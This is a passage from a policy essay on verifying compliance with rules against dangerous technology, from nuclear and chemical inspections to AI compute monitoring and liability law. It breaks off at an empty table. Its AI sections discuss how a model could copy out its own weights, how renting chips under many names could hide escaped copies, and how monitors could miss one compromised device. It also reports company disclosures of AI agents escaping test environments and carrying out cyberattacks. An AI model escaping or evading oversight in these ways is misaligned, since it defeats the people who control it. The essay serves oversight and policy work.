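Visiting all 200 laboratories would improve the odds of catching a violator, but most alarms would be false, as with software that screens declarations. If one laboratory is violating the rule, and a visit exposes a violator 90% of the time but wrongly flags 5% of innocent laboratories, only about 8% of alarms are real. A second, independent check of every flagged laboratory, with the same error rates, would raise that share to about 62%. It would also let more violators go, because the chance of catching one in both checks is 81%, compared with 90% for a single visit. And the checks may not be independent,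 since an innocent oddity that misled the first inspector could easily mislead the second.

### The inspection game

These calculations treat the violator's behaviour as fixed, but laboratories and inspectors respond to each other. In *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, the political scientist Tsebelis (1989) used the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for treating a thinking opponent like the weather. Unlike rain, police patrols depend on how people behave, and become less frequent when drivers keep to the speed limit.

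In the simplest version of the game, a visit always catches a violation and prevents the harm. A laboratory gains G from a violation that nobody detects. If the inspector catches it, it loses that gain and pays a penalty P. When the inspector visits with probability q, a violation is worth on average

(1 − q) × G − q × P

The laboratory's expected gain from violating the rule is zero when q = G/(G + P). It does better to violate the rule when q is below that rate and to comply when q is above it.

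The inspector makes a similar calculation. A visit costs c, and an undetected violation causes a loss of L (here the harm done, not the punishment). If the laboratory violates the rule with probability v, the expected loss without a visit is v × L, so a visit is worthwhile only if v is above c/L.

Neither side can settle on a fixed choice. If the laboratory always complied, the inspector would stop visiting to save money, and then the laboratory would start to cheat. The only stable outcome is for both to act at random, where the inspector visits at a rate of G/(G + P) and the laboratory violates the rules at a rate of c/L. Tsebelis's general equations give the same two fractions with these payoffs.

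For example, if G is $1 million, P $4 million, c $50,000 and L $5 million, inspectors will visit 20% of laboratories and 1% of laboratories will violate the rule. Among 200 laboratories, that means 40 visits and two violators. If the penalty rises to $9 million, inspectors cut their visits to 20, and there are still two violators. The heavier penalty deters laboratories at first, but the inspectors then find nothing and visit less often, which makes cheating attractive again. Tsebelis showed that rewards for good behaviour also leave the number of violators unchanged.

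Violations fall if inspections become cheaper or if the inspector has more to lose from missing a violation (L). An escaped replicator could do enormous harm, but the inspector might lose only some of its reputation, so its L may be far too small.

Tsebelis's result, that the severity of punishment does not affect offending, depends on inspectors being free to adjust their visits and on laboratories noticing when they do. *Does Punishment Matter?*, a reply to Tsebelis that draws mainly on British research, revises his game-theoretic model and concludes that severity may affect offending.

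Inspectors can also escape the trap by committing themselves in advance. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) shows that if an inspector commits to the right random schedule, the other side does best to comply for as long as inspections remain. Suppose inspectors announce that they will visit 21% of laboratories every year, chosen by public lottery, whether or not they ever catch anyone. With a $4 million penalty, cheating stops paying at an inspection rate of 20%, so a laboratory that cares only about money will comply. A heavier penalty then becomes useful, because at $9 million inspectors can announce 11% and get the same compliance for about half the cost. *Putting the Other Side "On Notice" Can Induce Compliance in Arms Control* extends the idea to inspections that sometimes miss a violation. If inspectors recognise only half of the violations at the laboratories they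 visit, they must double the announced rate.

It is hard to keep funding inspections that find nothing. A legislature looking for savings will notice that the inspectors have found no violations, although this may be because the inspections deter them. An inspection rate fixed by treaty or statute is more believable than an agency's promise to keep inspecting.

### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) comes close to such a commitment. Between 1988 and 1995 it developed criteria that set how often and how intensively it checked each type of plant and material, regardless of how much it trusted the country.

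Its basic method is accounting. Inspectors take the opening stock of nuclear material, add what arrived, subtract what left, and compare the result with what they measure. The agency aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly enough that someone might be able to make a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235. How often inspectors must visit depends on how quickly someone could turn the material into weapon parts. The agency estimates that this would take 7–10 days for plutonium metal, one to three weeks for pure plutonium compounds, and one to three months for plutonium still inside used reactor fuel. Seals and cameras monitor the material between visits.

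An operator can deceive inspectors by falsifying records, substituting dummy fuel, or borrowing material from another plant until they leave. For this reason, *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) analyses material accounting as a game as well as a statistical problem. Measurement error can also hide some theft. If a plant handles 5,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 0.5%, the uncertainty is 25 kg, or about three significant quantities.

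North Korea went through nearly the whole sequence. In 1992 it declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times. The IAEA asked to see two undeclared waste sites, North Korea refused, and in 1993 the agency reported the country to the UN Security Council. The verification worked well, but the enforcement did not stop North Korea from testing a nuclear bomb in 2006.

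In Iraq, inspectors missed the violation altogether. Before 1991 they regularly visited the Tuwaitha nuclear centre and found the declared material in place. After the Gulf War, other inspectors uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, part of it in buildings at Tuwaitha that the earlier teams had not been entitled to enter. The sampling formula applies only to listed sites, so an unlisted site has no chance of a routine visit, however many inspectors there are.

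Discoveries of this kind led to the Additional Protocol of 1997, an optional agreement that gives the IAEA more information and access to more places. Inspectors can wipe surfaces with clean cotton and analyse single particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across. In 2019 and 2020 they used this wider access at three undeclared places in Iran. The IAEA's director general told its board that they had found man-made uranium particles at all three.

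Even so, the IAEA is cautious about concluding that all of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use. In 2024 it applied safeguards in 190 states, 137 of which had both a comprehensive agreement and the Protocol. It reached that conclusion for only 75 of the 137. For another 61, it concluded only that the declared material was in peaceful use. Countries that receive the broader conclusion may then get fewer routine checks at some plants. This saves money, but the inspection game predicts this kind of relaxation, so it is sensible for the agency to make some visits at random and at short notice.

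Inspectors can also lose access. They have not verified Iran's 440 kg of highly enriched uranium since the military attacks of June 2025, and a year later the IAEA (2026) reported that it had lost track of the material. According to the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, the uranium was enriched to as much as 60%. At 60%, it would contain about ten significant quantities. The IAEA's planning figure for converting highly enriched uranium compounds into weapon parts is one to three weeks. The IAEA bases that figure on working factories, which Iran may no longer have. Even so, inspectors designed their timetable to give warning within weeks, and they have had no access for far longer.

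### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has worked very well for declared weapons. Its inspectorate, the OPCW (2023), confirmed in July 2023 that the United States had destroyed the last munition in any member's declared stockpile. Costanzi (2023) puts the total destroyed worldwide at 72,304 metric tons.

Inspectors have had much more difficulty with undeclared weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a nerve agent attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. By January 2016, the OPCW had verified the destruction of all the chemical weapons Syria had declared, and by July 2018 it had verified the destruction of 27 declared production facilities (OPCW, 2023). But the declaration was incomplete. In a UN Security Council meeting, officials were still asking how much nerve agent Syria had made at a plant where it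 claimed never to have produced chemical weapons. The research institute SIPRI notes that reports of chemical attacks in Syria continued until 2019.

In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied responsibility. Less than six months before the attack, the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of Russia's declared chemical weapons stockpile. Inspectors who can account for thousands of tons may still miss the few grams needed for an assassination, and a single culture of mirror bacteria could be even smaller.

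Challenge inspections were supposed to deal with hidden sites. A member can request one anywhere on another member's territory, and the host has no right to refuse, though a three-quarters majority of the treaty's executive council can block the request. No member is known to have requested one. After the Salisbury attack, Britain asked the OPCW only to help identify the poison.

Governments have understandable reasons for not requesting challenge inspections. A request may expose the intelligence source behind it or invite a challenge in return. The host may also have time to clean up, so that inspectors find nothing and the accuser looks foolish. Some members may have settled their doubts privately. But the threat of inspection deters violators only if they think someone will carry it out, and after decades without a request they could reasonably put q close to zero. If an international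 body had to make a few challenge inspections every year, chosen partly by lot, being selected would no longer carry a stigma.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the negotiators discussed inspecting the sites of suspicious tremors. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recounts that Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the American government wanted seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty and spying a government was willing to accept, rather than a seismologist's estimate.

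Von Stengel also has a formula for an inspector who must spread a fixed number of visits over a longer period, which gives a rough idea of how much extra inspections could reduce the gain from cheating. In a simple example, a government wants to cheat in one month of the year and can see every visit. If inspectors come that month, they catch it, and it loses as much as it would otherwise have gained. Under these assumptions, its average payoff is 55% of the full gain with three inspections a year and 10% with seven. A small quota helps the government partly because inspectors may use it up early and leave the rest of the year unguarded.

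Real inspections would have followed seismic signals, so the percentages are only illustrative. The larger quota clearly deters better, but mathematics cannot determine whether 10% is low enough or whether the improvement justifies four more visits by foreign officers. American opponents of a ban stressed that the Soviet Union might muffle an explosion in a huge underground cavity. Supporters replied that this would be difficult and that the consequences of getting caught would be serious. Daley points out that both sides made technical claims, and that neither side's standard followed from the science alone.

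The governments did not agree on how many inspections to allow. The treaty they signed in August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors.

Governments can come to accept inspections they once refused. The Soviet Union rejected on-site inspections for most of the Cold War, but by the early 2000s, according to the Arms Control Association, Russian inspectors could visit American facilities without the local press noticing. *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the later New START treaty allowed each side up to 18 short-notice inspections of nuclear bases a year. Daley suggests that rivals test their monitoring methods together before their positions harden. Scientists did this for a full nuclear test ban, though it took them two decades.

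### What informants add

An informant can give inspectors the address of an undeclared site, which random visits cannot. Pasechnik did this for the Soviet germ weapons programme. In 1991 an Iraqi engineer who had fled told American officials about the machines Iraq was using to enrich uranium. Weeks later, UN inspectors photographed lorries carrying the machines away from a military site while guards fired warning shots.

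The formula for the chance of at least one violation can also be used to calculate the chance of at least one report. Suppose ten people know about a forbidden experiment, and each has a 3% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one reports it is 26%, well above the 5% from random visits in the earlier example. If legal protection and a trusted place to report raised each person's chance to 10%, the chance of at least one report would be 65%. A very small team would be much less likely to be exposed, and the calculation assumes that people decide independently, whereas colleagues often influence each other. Several scientists knew of He Jiankui's plans, and none of them reported the project in time to stop it.

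Informants take serious risks. In 1992 the Russian chemist Vil Mirzayanov revealed that his country had developed a new class of nerve agents, now known as Novichoks. The authorities arrested him and tried him for disclosing state secrets, but dropped the case in 1994. His warning was accurate, but the Chemical Weapons Convention's members did not add Novichoks to its lists of controlled chemicals until 2019, the year after the Salisbury attack.

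A tip is a good reason to send inspectors but a very poor substitute for inspections, because some informants lie. An Iraqi refugee in Germany, code-named Curveball, described mobile laboratories for making biological weapons, and the US government presented his story to the UN Security Council in February 2003. UN inspectors had by then returned to Iraq and found no such laboratories, but Vice President Dick Cheney had already called their inspections "at best useless", according to the Arms Control Association. The United States invaded in March. Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had made the story up.

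### Protection for AI staff

If an AI company skipped a test for self-copying, or found a copy of its model on an outside computer, its staff would probably know long before anyone else, but they may have a lot to lose by reporting it. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after it became public. *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, argues that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements still discourage AI workers from going to the federal government.

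Existing protection for informants is patchy. A California law that took effect in January 2026 protects some employees of the largest developers, mainly those whose job is to deal with serious safety risks. The U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill sponsored by senators from both parties, would forbid employers to punish staff who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations. Legisletter's *S. 1792*, which tracks the bill, lists no action since the Senate referred it to a committee on 15 May 2025.

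In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (July 2026) judged that the bill already met most of the requirements of good legislation. Two of the gaps they identified are important for a voluntary rule. The bill might not cover contract evaluators, who are among the few outsiders who see a model's dangerous abilities before release. It might also fail to protect employees who report violations of state AI laws, including California's, which requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. An employee who revealed that a company had ignored its published promise might therefore have no federal protection, even if the bill passed.

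## Verifying how AI developers use their computing power

An employee of an AI company might report a secret training run, but inspectors would still need a way to check the report. Most proposals for checking whether developers follow AI rules rely on tracking their computers. Training one of the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips working for months, and the chips need buildings, cooling and a great deal of electricity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considered tracking other things a developer needs, such as electricity and algorithms, but electricity has too many other uses, and algorithms are small enough for anyone to hide.

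The chips also come from very few suppliers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms supply the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML builds the most advanced chip-printing machines. In this respect, training a large model is more like enriching uranium than building molecular machines out of carbon.

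### One check from start to finish

Suppose the United States and China agree to declare in advance every training run above 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Daley uses a rule of this kind as a test case. The Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so 10,000 of them would reach the threshold in about 29 days.

Each government starts by listing its AI chips and their owners. Inspectors visit a random sample of sites, check the chips' serial numbers against the list, and install cameras to show whether anyone removes a chip. They add new chips to the list when the chips leave the factory.

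Between visits, the chips can answer signals from servers at known places. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds is at most 1,000 km away. The chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it. Anyone who extracts the key can have another computer answer while the real chip sits elsewhere. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) doubt that existing chips protect their keys well enough against a government.

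The companies also keep logs of what their chips did. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in 30 days. If the logs account for 95% of these, the remaining 360,000 are about a twentieth of a run at the threshold, so the site alone could not have hidden such a run that month. Twenty such sites together could have, if their owner can link distant chips efficiently.

Because a developer's training log may be false, inspectors pick random stretches of the claimed training and repeat them. They start from one saved copy of the model and check whether the repeated training produces something close to the next saved copy. They do this on computers that both governments trust not to leak information. Power meters can show whether the chips did more work than the developer declared. A clever developer might still invent a log that passes these checks, and nobody yet has a complete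 defence against this.

Finally, the inspectors have to look for undeclared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for 100 hidden sites of 10,000 chips each.

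A government that wants to cheat will choose whichever verification step is easiest to defeat. If inspectors have a 90% chance of catching a false log but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden site, it will build a hidden site, and the chance of catching it will be 20%. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, but the eight sets of proposals they reviewed focus mostly on monitoring known chips.

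### The six layers

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify how AI developers use their computing power. Each could in principle detect everything from false logs to hidden sites.

| Layer | What it could reveal | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features built into AI chips | Which code and data each chip used | Attackers have often broken such features | Needs research |
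| Taps on the connections between chips | Traffic that does not fit the declared work | The strongest version needs redesigned equipment | Needs research |
| Power meters and other sensors, with repeated runs | Work missing from the log | Small violations disappear in measurement error | Needs research |
| Whistleblower programmes | Anything staff know about | Accomplices may be few and loyal | Could start soon |
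| Interviews with staff | Accounts that contradict each other | Some people lie well | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Violations of any kind, including hidden sites | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence | Already exists |

If each layer missed half of all violations and the layers were independent, only one violation in 64 would escape all six. But Baker and colleagues expect that governments could get around the three technical layers until much more research is done. The other three depend largely on people failing to keep a secret, so a small and loyal team might evade all three. OpenAI credited 287 people with work on its GPT-4 model, and Google credited 1,254 with Gemini. Teams that large would probably struggle to keep a secret, but they could shrink as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

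Security flaws in a chip's hardware are particularly expensive to fix because they usually last for the life of the chip. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Taps and sensors look more practical because engineers can add some versions to existing chips.

### Inspectors or better chips

Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about low-technology methods. In late 2024, they judged that a chip registry and physical counts could start within a year if governments wanted them, but that secure location signals were at least two years away. Giving inspectors more access can often make up for missing technology.

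One favoured method requires no access to the developer's code. Engineers divide a data centre's chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections can carry text to and from users, but not the huge volume of data that chips exchange when they train a large model together. Inspectors can check the cables and watch them with cameras. The method would obstruct some legitimate work, such as generating video, and new ways of training over slow connections could defeat it.

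A more ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. A small secure processor sits beside the AI chip in an enclosure that disables the chip if someone tampers with it. The processor can confirm what the chip has done, or stop the chip from running without a valid licence. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

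Both governments would have to trust the processor. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest using two processors, one made by each side, and locking the device if their outputs differ. They also suggest testing a random sample of finished devices. If inspectors test one device in 1,000, they have a 63% chance of picking at least one compromised device when 1,000 are compromised, but only a 0.1% chance when just one is.

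Progress in 2026 was mostly in research rather than in practice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classifies physical inspection and power monitoring as usable now, and meters inside chips, proof of training and hardware off-switches as still at the research stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a machine-learning conference paper, proposes recording everything that enters or leaves a group of AI computers, without relying on a processor that both sides trust. These records would provide raw evidence for checking a log, but the method does not address hidden sites.

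Practical trials have been modest. Baker and colleagues describe one in which the UK AI Security Institute used chip security features to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. The participants were cooperating, so the trial is weak evidence of how well the features would withstand a hostile government.

### Location checks in US law

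The US Congress is closer to requiring location checks, though its aim is to stop smuggling. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way to show whether anyone has diverted them. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), this could mean site inspections, company statements or location signals. In March 2026 the chipmakers' association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, later said that Nvidia staff had privately told him the company could meet them. Nvidia has not confirmed this.

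The committee version of March 2026 gave the government up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill allows "periodic" audits, which need not be random or at short notice, so a smuggler could prepare for them. The objection is sound, though Rehman claims no legal expertise.

By early December the bill was part of the annual defence package. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed gave it on 3 December. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) lists the bill in the House text released on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, expected a House vote as early as that week. If Congress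 passes the bill, it will help officials find out where a chip is, but not what it is computing.

### Copying a finished model

All these methods work much better for a rule about large training runs than for a rule against uncontrolled replication. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Over a connection limited to 10 megabytes a second, a thief, or the model itself, could send it out in about 28 hours. Sixteen H100s have enough memory to run it, and in a year they would perform at most about 2% of 10²⁵ operations, far below the threshold.

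Monitoring might still help keep the model from escaping. Baker and colleagues think that secure chips or network taps might confirm that every copy of the weights stays encrypted and that only monitored chips can decrypt it. They doubt that power meters or staff reports would catch a small escape. Scher and Thiergart propose keeping the weights inside one closely monitored data centre. But Aarne and Petrie warn that an attacker may need to compromise only one device to extract a powerful model, and testing one device in 1,000 would almost certainly miss that device.

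Computing records might reveal an escape once there were many copies. A thousand copies of this model would need 16,000 chips, and companies that rent out chips could notice the demand. But if each copy rented its chips under a different name, the demand might seem to come from a thousand small businesses.

Requiring developers to declare large training runs before they start can also give inspectors early warning. Inspectors can then ask how the developer will test the model for self-copying and who will guard the weights.

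### Why a threshold weakens

Better methods let developers train an equally capable model with less computation. Suppose a run needs N₀ chips for a month today, and the computation required falls by a factor of f each year. After t years, the same result takes

N = N₀ / fᵗ

If f is 3, a run that needs 10,000 chips today will need about 1,100 in two years and about 120 in four. Faster chips would reduce the number further.

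Koopmanschap and Barten describe what an observer would see at sites of roughly these sizes. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs large water-cooled chillers, which look odd on such a small building. A site with 1,000 can use the air-cooled equipment found on hospitals and hotels. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container, and millions of ordinary commercial customers each use as much electricity. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The sample was tiny, and intelligence agencies may do better. But a government could also deliberately hide much larger sites from a search.

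Governments could lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient, but they would then have to monitor many more universities and ordinary businesses. Baker and colleagues accept that verification cannot hold back a given capability forever. They see it as a way to give people time to study the newest models and prepare defences before everyone has those models.

Anyone who downloads a model's openly released weights can copy it, run it or train it further with far less computation than the original training run took. One draft treaty that Koopmanschap and Barten examined therefore sets a separate limit of 10²³ operations for further training. Sixteen H100 chips would take about six months to reach that limit, so a small group could make considerable changes without breaking the rule. Daley adds that reasoning models can gain abilities without a new training run by computing for longer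 when they answer.

### Better monitoring and better spying

More powerful monitoring could solve some of these problems, but Daley argues that it could also make governments less willing to accept monitoring. A government worries about what a rival could learn from its records, so it hands over less. The rival is then less certain that the government is complying and asks for more. The agreement's opponents within the rival country use the remaining doubt to demand a stricter standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires still more access, which renews the first government's fear of spying.

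AI strengthens both sides of this loop. Software that can spot a secret training run can also use data on chip failures to work out how reliable a country's computers are, or combine power use with hiring records to guess when its next model will be ready. Governments also have to consider what a future system might find in data they hand over today.

Suppose a secure device reports once a day whether a data centre is taking part in a large training run. A year of reports contains only 365 bits, which is too little information to steal a model but enough to reveal when the laboratory does its large training runs.

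Daley's main remedy is "filterability", which means designing monitoring to separate evidence of compliance from other secrets and to let the inspected country check what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. To keep opponents from citing every imaginable trick as proof that verification is hopeless, independent teams would test the tricks under agreed assumptions and publish how well they worked, but not how to perform them. Daley also recommends joint testing, which would have to run in short cycles because AI changes too fast for a programme lasting decades.

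Daley does not claim to have measured how strong the loop is, and admits that nobody knows whether filterability would work against a determined state. The argument also depends on both countries wanting warning of each other's progress. A country that expected a short lead to become permanent would have little reason to join.

The loop seems plausible, though better technology would not necessarily make it worse. A device that reports only yes or no may give more reassurance than an inspector while revealing much less. Reporting promptly without revealing too much is harder. If the device reported once a quarter instead of every day, it would hide most of the laboratory's schedule. But a 29-day training run could end two months before the inspectors learned of it, and someone could copy the finished weights in about a day.

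## Liability, insurance and national law

If an AI company's public promise not to train a model is purely voluntary, nobody can fine the company or stop the training, even when a power meter shows that the company is breaking the promise. Within one country, though, the promise can gain legal force. An insurer can make it a condition of cover, a court can use it to judge whether the company was careless, a consumer agency can treat breaking it as deception, and a legislature can write it into law.

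### Making developers insure

Bill Joy suggested that nanotechnology developers should have to carry insurance. Jacobstein said this was about "closing the economic incentives loop". Drivers already have to insure their cars. An insurer loses money when a customer has an accident, so it has a reason to check the customer's safeguards and to charge careless customers more.

Suppose a laboratory has a 1% chance each year of an accident that costs $10 million. An insurer that only breaks even will charge it $100,000 a year. If making its replicators depend on an artificial nutrient cuts the chance to 0.2%, the premium drops to $20,000. The safeguard saves the laboratory money if it costs less than $80,000 a year, even if the director thinks an accident is very unlikely. *Soft law 2.0*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, also lists insurance cover among the benefits that persuade organisations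 to follow voluntary rules.

Car insurers can set premiums because they have data on thousands of collisions a year, but nobody has comparable data on replicator escapes. By the 3/N rule used earlier for testing bacteria, 3,000 laboratory-years without an escape would show only that each laboratory's yearly chance of an escape is probably below one in 1,000. If an escape could cause $1 trillion of damage, the break-even premium for each laboratory could be anything from almost nothing to $1 billion a year. An insurer also could not spread the risk across its customers, because one escaped replicator might lead all of them to claim at once.

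Insurers usually cap what they will pay. If the chance of an escape is one in 1,000 each year, a policy with a $100 million cap has an expected cost to the insurer of $100,000 a year, whether the escape would do $1 billion of damage or $1 trillion. The insurer would therefore reward a safeguard against small accidents, but would have no financial reason to reward one that only reduces damage above the cap. Insurers may also refuse to cover the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI.

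### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear power is the strongest working example of insurance combined with peer review. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the companies that ran reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include engineers from other companies, visit each plant about every two years, watch the staff at work and grade the plant. INPO keeps the grades from the public, but chief executives learn how their plants compare with the rest. The companies also own a mutual insurer, which requires INPO membership and takes the grades into account when it sets premiums.

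Each company has good reason to care about the others' safety, because another serious accident could turn the public against every nuclear plant, and the mutual insurer makes them share the cost of damage. In 1979 they could also discuss their mistakes fairly freely, because most had regional monopolies and did not compete. AI companies also fear each other's accidents, but a company that gives a frank account of its failure could help a rival.

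INPO also has the backing of a regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors and can close them. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In March 1987 the regulator learned that control room operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then put pressure on the company's board, and the company's top executives left. Both bodies can still miss a serious problem. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole about 15 cm deep that acid had eaten into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Neither body had found the damage in its reviews.

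Private insurers cover only part of the loss from a nuclear accident. Under a 1957 US law, the Price-Anderson Act, each site carries about $500 million of private liability insurance. After a larger accident, all the operators contribute, up to a total of roughly $16 billion, and Congress decides what happens beyond that. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan has cost well over $100 billion. Uncontrolled replication could cause even larger losses because, unlike a damaged reactor, the source of the harm can copy itself.

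### When a guideline becomes the standard of care

People harmed by an escaped replicator could sue its maker. In an American negligence case, they must show that the maker failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. In 1947 the judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula. If B is the cost of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the harm, leaving it out is careless when

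B < P × L

A safeguard that removes a one-in-1,000 chance of $5 billion in damage prevents an expected loss of $5 million, so a careful laboratory would pay $1 million for it. Juries rarely have such figures, so a published guideline can matter a great deal in court. If a respected professional body recommended the safeguard and most laboratories adopted it, victims of an accident could offer this as evidence of what a reasonable laboratory does. A laboratory that ignored the guideline could then owe large damages, even though no government enforced it.

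Following common practice does not always protect a defendant. In a 1932 case, two tugboats had lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand still held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry may lag behind what is reasonable. AI companies could not count on a weak code they wrote themselves to protect them.

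A legislature can make the protection explicit. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) describes how Ohio, Iowa, Connecticut, Utah and other states give an organisation a defence against data breach lawsuits if its security programme follows a voluntary federal framework for computer security or a similar industry standard.

The legal weight of a company's own safety policy is less certain. Many American courts let the jury see the policy but do not let it alone define reasonable care, partly because that could lead companies to write weaker policies.

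Some activities are so dangerous that whoever carries them out is liable for the resulting harm even if they took care. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), an English case about a reservoir that had flooded a neighbour's mine, the House of Lords made the reservoir's owner pay although he had not been careless himself. It held that anyone who brings onto their land something likely to cause harm if it escapes keeps it at their own risk. American courts apply a similar rule to activities such as blasting. The rule seems to fit an escaped organism, but it is harder to predict whether courts would apply it to an escaped AI model. Either way, the victims would have to trace the replicator to its maker, and the maker could pay no more than it owned.

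### False promises to consumers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against a company that deceives the public. Broadly, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. If a company advertises that it tests every model for self-copying and then sells an untested one, the FTC could act without having to decide whether the test was necessary.

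The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind. Instead, it obtains an order against the company, which can then be fined more than $50,000 for each violation of the order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after the agency accused it of violating an earlier privacy order. The agency might also struggle to show that a safety promise affected customers' choices, since few people read a safety framework before they pay for a chatbot. Companies cannot deceive customers with promises they never made, so this kind of enforcement could also encourage vaguer promises.

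The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating AI companies. According to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026), the investigation had begun that summer, and Anthropic and OpenAI had both reported AI agents escaping from test environments and carrying out cyberattacks. Technology leaders had signed a self-regulation accord at the White House the day before the FTC's confirmation (Ruberry, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026).

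Two weeks later the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. The subpoenas cover records of security incidents and safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials (Curi, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, 2026). The request for marketing materials suggests the FTC may compare what the companies told customers with what they did. But it had not publicly accused either company of breaking the law, and *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that early reports did not identify any specific conduct under investigation.

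On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) presents this as appearing to confirm Anthropic's warning to investors that it would face disproportionate government scrutiny. The demand is weak evidence of disproportionate scrutiny, because OpenAI also received a subpoena and people at other AI companies had to testify.

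In October eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes Iowa's attorney general, who accused the company of claiming that ChatGPT was safe while the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged violence. OpenAI replied that it had industry-leading protections for young users and that no system could be perfect. The suits do not concern self-copying, but they may show whether a court will treat a general assurance of safety as a factual claim that can be false.

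### Statutes and an executive order

California's SB 53 mainly requires companies to publish and follow their own rules. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. These developers must explain in their published frameworks how they handle catastrophic risks, including a model that evades its developer's control, but each company chooses its own safeguards. A company may weaken its safeguards if it publishes the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days. The Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI's programming model concerned the kind of issue this law covers, but it has led to no known penalty.

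The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden companies to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's.

The European Union's AI Act goes further than either. It requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and its preamble lists models that copy themselves among these risks. Companies still choose most of their safeguards, but the European Commission can find those safeguards inadequate and order changes or have a model withdrawn. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out detailed procedures, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

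| Rule | What it requires | Maximum penalty | Enforcement by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
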